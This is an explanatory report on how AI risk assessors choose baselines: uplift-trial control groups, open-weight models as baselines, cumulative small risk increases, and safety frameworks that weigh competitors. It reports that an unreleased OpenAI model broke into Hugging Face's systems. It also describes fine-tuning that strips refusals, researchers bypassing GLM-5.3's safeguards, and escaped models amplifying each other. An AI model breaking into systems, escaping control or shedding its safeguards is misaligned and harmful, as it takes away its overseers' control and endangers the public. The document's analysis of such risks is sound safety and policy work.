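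The plan-writing trial had an unusual second baseline. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. Comparing each person's two versions removes differences in talent between groups, but some of any improvement could have come from the extra day's work, because no group revised its plans without AI. The trial also compared people who wrote their first plan with AI to people who wrote it without, which avoids this problem.

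All these results become outdated quickly. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models it tested were at least six months old. METR recommends a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a good benchmark, but it took more than a year for a team of four.

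### The disappearing control group

A trial can measure the effect of AI only if the control group doesn't use it. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and ordinary software has AI built in. Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools on the study's laptops and the laboratory's network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to search through Google's "Web" tab, which hides the summaries. They monitored the AI tools on their own platform but couldn't rule out that people used other tools.

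When people in the control group use AI, the measured uplift shrinks. If a fraction *s* of the control group gets AI's full benefit, the measured uplift is (1 − *s*) times the true uplift. Four people in 76 make little difference, and excluding them changed none of the trial's conclusions. But if half the control group had AI, a true uplift of 20 percentage points would be measured as 10, and an assessor might judge the model harmless only because many people already used something like it.

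Blocking AI tools doesn't fully recreate a world without AI. Language models may have written some of the web pages the control group reads. People who have relied on chatbots for years may also have become worse at searching without them, which would make the uplift look larger than it would have been for people who never had AI. A court applying a statute that excludes information available without AI would face the same problem.

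The control group in the laboratory trial also couldn't get help from other people. The researchers blocked email and messaging and didn't allow questions on forums. This made it easier to isolate the chatbot's effect, but in a world without AI, a determined novice could have asked an expert. Someone with a chatbot might have had a smaller advantage over that novice.

### Risks with nothing to subtract

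For loss of control, the baseline risk is zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the estimate. There are no earlier cases from which to take a base rate, and no control group could attempt the same thing without AI. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is undefined, because it would mean dividing by zero, so an assessor who reported only ratios would have to leave loss of control out.

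A national estimate that adds the risk of AI misuse to the risk of losing control of AI combines figures based on different kinds of evidence. Suppose a government puts the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% and the risk of losing control of an AI system also at 1.5%. If the epidemic risk would be 0.3% without AI, then AI adds 1.2 percentage points through misuse and 1.5 through loss of control. The misuse figure has some support from history and experiments, while the loss-of-control figure depends almost entirely on judgement, but publishing only their total would present them as equally well supported.

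Engineers in older industries can estimate the risk of events that have never happened by listing the ways a machine could fail and calculating the chance of each. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that this method suits AI without major changes. A reactor has known parts and a known range of operating conditions, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to notice.

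Some forms of misuse have the same problem. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. Unskilled hackers don't do this today, so the baseline has zero attackers and zero attempts. Modellers have no existing numbers to adjust, so they have to invent the numbers for a world with AI.

### Net and gross risk

AI may also prevent catastrophes. It could find software flaws before criminals do, spot an outbreak early or speed up the design of a vaccine. Gross risk is the danger that AI adds, and net risk is that danger minus the danger it removes. In the earlier example of two states, the annual chance of catastrophe was 0.3% without AI and 1.4% with all of it, so the net risk was 1.1 percentage points. If AI prevents a third of the catastrophes that would have happened without it, it removes 0.1 points of risk, so the gross risk must be 1.2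 points.

A full comparison with a world without AI gives the net change in risk if the estimate for the world with AI includes its protective uses. The existing estimates mostly leave these out. Murray and colleagues exclude defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. They also assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI, so their estimate of added risk is a gross figure, before any reduction from safeguards or defensive uses. The uplift trials have no participants acting as defenders.

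The choice of event can also hide AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute asked only about epidemics that people cause, so if AI prevented a natural pandemic, the forecast would not change. A health ministry would want to count both, and with natural pandemics included, AI could add less risk overall or even reduce it.

Which figure a government should use depends on its decision. If it is deciding whether to have AI at all, it needs the net figure, because a ban would remove the protection along with the danger. But a government can usually keep the protection without the danger, for example by giving vaccine researchers access to abilities that it withholds from the public. The net figure would then make an avoidable risk look like an unavoidable part of getting the benefit. Gross risk shows how much risk there is for safeguards to remove, and publishing both figures makes it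 harder to trade danger off against protection unnoticed.

### Using a date instead

Nobody can observe what today's world would be like without AI, so assessors often use an earlier date as a baseline, as Anthropic did with 2023. A date is easy to check, so it would also be convenient to use in a treaty.

A baseline defined by a year leaves open whether it includes that year's AI. A threshold that refers to the best models of 2023 is not strictly a comparison with a world without AI, because those models included GPT-4. For biological weapons, the difference may be small, because the trials with GPT-4 and other models from the summer of 2023 found no clear advantage over the internet. However, those trials were too small to rule out a modest advantage. The difference may also be small for hacking, because as late as May 2024, GPT-4o solved only an eighth of the tasks in one of the benchmarks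 that Murray and colleagues used.

Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which can distort a comparison with a past date. For example, Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which the average ransomware payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Against a fixed 2024 baseline, AI would appear to have halved the average payment. An assessor can correct for this by estimating what the risk would be today without AI, but using a fixed date was meant to avoid the need for that estimate.

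Researchers also can't easily recreate the conditions of 2023, because search engines have changed and developers withdraw old closed models. But they can still use the results of past trials. Before the laboratory trial, its designers assumed that 18.8% of people using only the internet would complete the core tasks, but 6.6% did. METR considers this measurement one of the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Later trials could use it as a fixed baseline if they kept the same tasks and recruited similar people. However, the figure is imprecise because it is based on only five successes. If a future trial found that 15% succeeded with newer AI, there would still be some doubt about how much of the rise was real.

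## What happens when existing open-weight models are the baseline?

On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. Four weeks earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on a general index of AI ability and Ergo scores 323. Amazon could argue that Ergo adds almost no risk relative to an open-weight baseline, because anyone who wants an AI system's help with a cyberattack could download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Amazon had kept Ergo private.

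The argument works because nobody can recall an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b.

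This permanence makes the baseline dependable, but it also means that mistakes can't be undone. If Kimi K3.1 Pro turns out to be dangerous, Ergo will still look harmless by comparison. The first open model to reach a dangerous level therefore needs the closest examination, because assessors will compare every later model with a world that already contains it.

A general index can also miss differences in dangerous abilities, so a convincing comparison has to test those abilities directly. Ergo could score lower than Kimi overall and still be better at helping someone grow viruses.

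### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such a comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model themselves, because they thought a determined attacker would do so and that testing the model as released wasn't enough. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

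They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it sets of specialist questions, including laboratory instructions in which another OpenAI model had planted errors. They compared the resulting model with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse.

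| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
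| Troubleshooting protocols that experts had never put online | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
| Four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

Retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, though not by much. Without retraining or a browser, another open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

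For hacking, they trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. This hardly helped, as the gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

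The hacking tests show that gpt-oss had low hacking ability in absolute terms, but they compared it only with o3, so they don't show how much it added to the hacking ability of open models. The biology tests compared it with other open models, but Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, which makes it look like more of an advance than it was. A real attacker might also have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, since OpenAI used small training sets and simple software tools around the model.

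The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, though the company also considered threat models and safeguards. The comparison with o3 mattered because it set a rough ceiling. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had placed o3 below that level. If another open model had already been above that level, a comparison with open models alone would have favoured releasing gpt-oss even if it was just as dangerous.

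### What anyone can download now

The hacking results went out of date within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the best closed American models reached step 28.5. The network had no defenders and differed from the ones OpenAI used, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. But an open model could now carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network by itself.

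Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also found that the model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in, without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with that ability, and had given it only to selected defenders.

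Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement of a rival's safeguards deserves some caution. The finding on ability has independent support. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public, but hadn't yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each cost roughly $1,000. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

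The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, but the test measured how willing the model was to answer and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct.

GLM-5.3 also shows why an assessor has to say which existing models are in the baseline. It offered nothing new compared with the best closed models, since Mythos Preview could already build exploits. But an ordinary criminal had no access to Mythos Preview, and the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. GLM-5.3 was therefore a large advance over the models that criminal could use. An assessor who includes every existing model in the baseline, even those behind working safeguards, will miss such advances.

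### Measuring the gap

How much a new closed model adds to an open-weight baseline depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually express this lag as the number of months between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score.

Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) uses a version of that index for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

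CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and it estimates an ability *θ* for every model and a difficulty *δ* for every task, so that

chance that model *i* solves task *j* = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ).

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. The method lets CAISI place models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests.

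| Measured by | Open model | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in hacking |
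| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matches closed models that are about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that aren't public, estimated a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what an attacker would get.

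The measured delay also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind when Raschka measured again on 3 December. The delay grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so a company that assesses its new model just before such a release will report a larger marginal risk than one that does so just after.

Most of these measurements probably understate what an attacker could do with open models. AISI says it made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability, and CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, which an attacker would remove.

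To see how much the delay changes an estimate, suppose that the risk from the most capable model people can obtain rises by 5% a month (an invented figure) as models improve. A model at today's closed frontier is about to become available to everyone, which would bring the annual risk of catastrophe to 1%. If open models are three months behind, the baseline risk is 1% ÷ 1.05³, or 0.86%, and the new model adds 0.14 points. If they are eight months behind, the baseline is 0.68% and the model adds 0.32 points. Two governments that agree about the new model could therefore publish estimates of its added risk that differ by more than a factor of two, because one used Raschka's delay and the other used CAISI's.

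A delay in months also doesn't show how much ability improved in that time. AISI found that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. If open models are just short of such a jump, a four-month delay can mean a very large difference in danger. CAISI's scale measures ability directly. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. A government estimating marginal risk should start from a difference like this one and use the delay only for planning. AISI treats the delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools.

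### Ten small steps

An open-weight baseline is a moving one, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10%, and that the risk starts at 1% a year. The first release may bring it to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. After ten releases it may be

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%.

All ten releases were within the limit, but the risk is now 2.6 times its original level. The permitted increase also grows with each release because it is a percentage of a larger total. The first release may add 0.10 points and the tenth 0.24.

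Ten releases could come quickly. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon together published at least nine major open-weight models in 2026. Some of these advanced the frontier, though often modestly. For instance, on a test of exploit-building, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July.

Alaga and Chen warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that if developers move towards baselines that include existing AI, each model may look safe because it adds little risk, while the total risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. They want developers to say which kind of baseline they use and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it reaches an unacceptable level.

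Developers of open models have given the same warning. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but added that developers should also consider absolute risk, because it could reach dangerous levels over a series of releases without any single large jump. Z.ai co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which asks developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold.

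A rule of this form allows any increase in risk if a developer splits it into small enough steps. Five successive models that each raise risk by 8.5% would all pass the 10% limit, although a single model with the same combined effect, a 50% increase, would fail. A company that publishes an improved model every few months does this without planning to. A stricter limit only slows the process. Risk can double within eight releases at 10% per release, and within 70 at 1%. Only a limit on the total would stop it, either as a ceiling on absolute risk or as a maximum increase over a fixed baseline.

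The calculation assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. But defenders can fix flaws, and Anthropic reports that the selected users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If defenders removed 5% of the current risk after every release, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 1.55 instead of 2.6. If they removed 10%, the risk would fall slightly. Whether risk accumulates therefore depends on whether releases add more than defences remove, and an assessor who compares each model only with the previous one cannot tell.

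### Does ignoring existing models waste effort?

Defenders of the open-weight baseline can reply that a fixed baseline leads to pointless precautions. Suppose a company trains a model with the abilities of GLM-5.3. Its marginal risk is high against a 2023 baseline, so the company spends months on filters and on protecting the weights from theft. But a thief who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to steal the new model, and a hacker blocked by the filters can switch to GLM-5.3. The precautions delay a useful product without protecting anyone. The same reasoning underlies the lighter measures for weaker open models in the framework from Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI, as well as an EU exemption tied to downloadable models.

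The reply holds for some precautions, but it depends on switching being easy. The same framework points out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A safeguard on a convenient commercial service may therefore still stop an amateur. This barrier is lower than it sounds, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. Using an open model can also be cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19.

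The reply also concerns only what one developer should do. A government can excuse a company from useless filters and still record that total risk has risen, so that it knows to spend more on, for example, hospital security.

### How the leader affects its own baseline

A leader that measures itself against existing open-weight models treats them as background conditions, though some come from its own companies, as gpt-oss and Ergo do. Others may have gained abilities from its closed models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the developer then publishes the weights, the leader's next system is compared with a baseline that its last system helped to raise, so it appears to add less.

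It is disputed how often open-weight models are distilled from frontier models. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weaker results at building exploits.

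Another explanation for how Chinese developers keep up, stressed in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, is speed of release. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have much better models in-house. The measured delay would then be short partly because American companies release late. GLM-5.3's skill at exploits is also weak evidence that copying isn't the full explanation, since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected users. But GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in April, was on sale to the public and could have been copied instead.

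In the two-state example, the leader reported 0.4 points against the open-weight baseline, because its systems raised the annual risk from 0.9% to 1.3%. Suppose that without the leader's programme, open models would have been weaker and the risk only 0.7%. The programme then accounts for 0.6 points, a third of which the leader's figure omits. The omitted 0.2 points depended on both the leader's decision to build a model worth copying and someone else's decision to publish the copy. It would therefore be unfair to attribute all of the omitted risk to the leader, but an open-weight baseline attributes none of it to the leader.

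## What happens when rivals' systems are the baseline?

A rival baseline includes competitors' closed systems as well as the downloadable models, and sometimes includes systems that competitors haven't built yet. Companies have described this comparison more explicitly than governments have, because many of them publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and which safeguards they will apply.

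By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

| Company | What the company considers | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether another developer has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI | Whether another developer has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
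| Google DeepMind | Whether public models with weaker security are about as capable | Weaker protection against theft |
| Meta | Whether the catastrophe could happen without this particular model | A rating below "Critical" |
| Microsoft | How much the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | A lower capability rating |
| Amazon | How much the model adds to "existing tools", which may include other models | A rating below the danger threshold |

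Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider what people can already do with the tools they have, which is close to an open-weight baseline, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI consider how careful a competitor is and may become less careful themselves in response.

Reviewers disagree about when Google DeepMind began taking competitors into account. Williams and colleagues date it to February 2025, when the company wrote that its own precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, find no provision for comparing risk with competitors until the September version of the company's framework. Both dates are defensible, because the February sentence was about competitors' conduct and the September provision compares models.

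Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they found is in biology, where one more laboratory studying a virus that many others already study may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

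### OpenAI's conditions

The most detailed clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It applies when another developer builds or releases a system that OpenAI would rate "High" or "Critical", its two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, such as biology or hacking, if it meets these conditions:

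- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These four conditions are stricter than anything in the other five frameworks, but OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase and no method for confirming what a competitor has done. They also don't apply when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which it does before any release that needs them. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release without a special announcement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

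The clause appears to have been in force at the start of September 2026, but OpenAI is revising the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework to rate a new model, Astra, "Critical" for hacking, and linked to the framework's April 2025 update. OpenAI had originally expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that level.

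### How Anthropic gave up a unilateral limit

Anthropic's early policy was based on absolute risk. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting the government.

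The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer was merely "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

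In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral limit altogether, giving several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic 2026). It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

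Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, but it won't commit to following the more demanding recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors were careless. Now it plans for weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

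In exchange, Anthropic accepted new duties to disclose risk. It must say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly because its own share is small, the report must also cover:

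- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Approval also becomes harder. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a sensible check because the people who most want to release a model need others' consent to rely on the comparison. But Anthropic doesn't define "a major role", and the extra disclosures depend on its own finding that industry-wide risk is high.

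Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, such as ones that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
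| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed |
| A competitor reduces an important risk much better than Anthropic does, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers the situation that was the main reason for the rewrite, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then have only its unconditional plans and its freedom to pause. Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the new policy, but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to claim it was adding little risk even when it wasn't.

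### What a company would need to know

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a competitor must judge three things correctly, which Williams and colleagues set out as steps: whether the competitor's model is dangerous enough to have passed the threshold, whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

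To use rivals' systems as a baseline, a company must first establish what those systems can do, which is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't yet determine whether its own model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows far less about a competitor's model and may have to rely on the competitor's published results, which may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, but neither company's framework requires it.

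Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A competitor may keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them, and others may leave no visible trace in the model's answers. Two companies can also get equally good results from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

Overrating a competitor's model or underrating its safeguards matters more than the opposite errors, because it leads a company to relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely. If a company had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being right at each of the argument's three steps, and its errors were independent, the chance that the whole argument holds would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

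### Where the third step fails

For misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which relaxing safeguards would leave total risk unchanged: attackers must know about the competitor's less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

They question the first two conditions. An attacker may use a famous model without knowing that an obscure one would be more helpful. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but the largest open models are hard to run. If OpenAI used its clause, attackers could learn from its public announcement that a competitor had a dangerous and poorly protected model.

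A small calculation shows why partial switching matters. Suppose 100 people ask a company's model for help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. A fraction *s* of those 90 then go to a competitor whose model always helps. The number who get help is

10 + 90*s*.

Without safeguards, all 100 would get help, so the safeguards stop 90(1 − *s*) of these people, where *s* is the share who switch to a rival's system. The safeguards stop nobody if everyone switches, but they still stop 18 people if four in five do. In that second case, a company that assumed everyone switches would remove the safeguards, believing they stopped nobody.

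The third condition is the least likely to hold, according to Williams and colleagues, because different models have different strengths. An attacker might use one to design a pathogen and another to find weaknesses in a supplier's security checks.

Even if all these conditions are met, the argument fails when applied to loss of control, because each system is a separate danger. Williams and colleagues add that if two poorly protected models both escaped, they might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. A competitor's recklessness is therefore a reason for more caution, since the world already faces more risk.

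Less dramatic accidents also follow this pattern. If a model sometimes encourages suicide or gives harmful medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and those victims are harmed even if another company's model is equally harmful.

OpenAI's clause does not separate these kinds of risk and can apply to all three areas the company tracks: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. For self-improvement, where losing control is a central worry, OpenAI would struggle to show that weaker safeguards hadn't meaningfully increased the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 exception required only that the company judge its own addition to the risk to be small, which is a much weaker test when several companies each make the same claim.

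### Race to the bottom

Even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly, the least careful one could still set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's rule requires a company to stay more protective than the competitor, but it doesn't limit how weak the competitor's protections can be. Suppose five companies each block 99% of dangerous requests and a sixth blocks 60%. If the five adopted OpenAI's rule and met its other conditions, each could drop to 61%. If a seventh company then entered the market blocking 30%, they could drop to 31%.

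An absolute limit would stop the decline, but companies haven't set one that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on how clearly they defined the level of risk the company would tolerate, and all scored below 25%. The standards can also fall gradually, through the same buildup of small steps that an open-weight baseline allows.

In theory, a clause like OpenAI's could discourage carelessness, because a company that drops its safeguards to save money gains less of an advantage if its competitors will then drop theirs. This only works if the careless company wants to beat those particular competitors and believes that they will respond. A developer that publishes its weights for free, or one backed by a government, may not care. If the threat fails and competitors drop their safeguards too, everyone is less safe.

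A related objection is that comparing oneself with competitors undermines cooperation. An agreement between developers would be valuable because it could change what all of them do, but each company's estimate treats the others' behaviour as fixed. A company that publicly calls its own contribution small also gives its competitors an excuse to say the same. Anthropic's duties to admit high absolute risk and to campaign for regulation partly answer this objection, because they make it harder for the company to use the comparison quietly. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should campaign harder, since by its own reasoning only collective action can solve the problem. OpenAI has also asked for help with coordination, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for slowing the frontier through joint action by developers, government measures and international collaboration.

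Anthropic replies that acting alone could make things worse. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence policy. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but the argument depends on how close the competitors are and how long the pause would last. Anthropic accepts that the competitors' closeness matters, since it promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

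Experience with lone pauses is limited, but OpenAI provides a recent case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its expanded monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. Two weeks after describing these measures, OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating and its release safeguards, so the slowdown hadn't made it give up on advanced models. This suggests that a leading developer can pause briefly and still continue developing advanced models. It doesn't refute Anthropic's concern about a pause that could last indefinitely while competitors keep going.

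### When the assessor is a state

A state that wants to use rivals' systems as its baseline has to take the same three steps, usually with less information. It can test models that a rival's companies have released, as the US government's testing centre did with DeepSeek and Kimi, but it can't easily test a system that a foreign laboratory or army keeps to itself. It may also know almost nothing about that system's safeguards. Intelligence agencies can fill some of the gap, but outsiders can't easily check an estimate based on secret information.

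The third step is also weaker for such systems. The argument that safeguards make no difference relies on attackers switching to the rival's model, but ordinary criminals can't use a system held in a foreign military laboratory. The main dangers are that someone steals it, the state misuses it, or its operators lose control of it. In these cases, one state's secret system rarely replaces another's, so both add risk. A rival baseline is therefore more convincing for publicly available chatbots than for the secret programmes that governments may fear most.

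A state also has no higher authority to appeal to. Anthropic can ask the US government to restrain its competitors, but a government that thinks its rival is reckless can only negotiate, threaten or act on its own.

### A rival that exists and a rival that someone predicts

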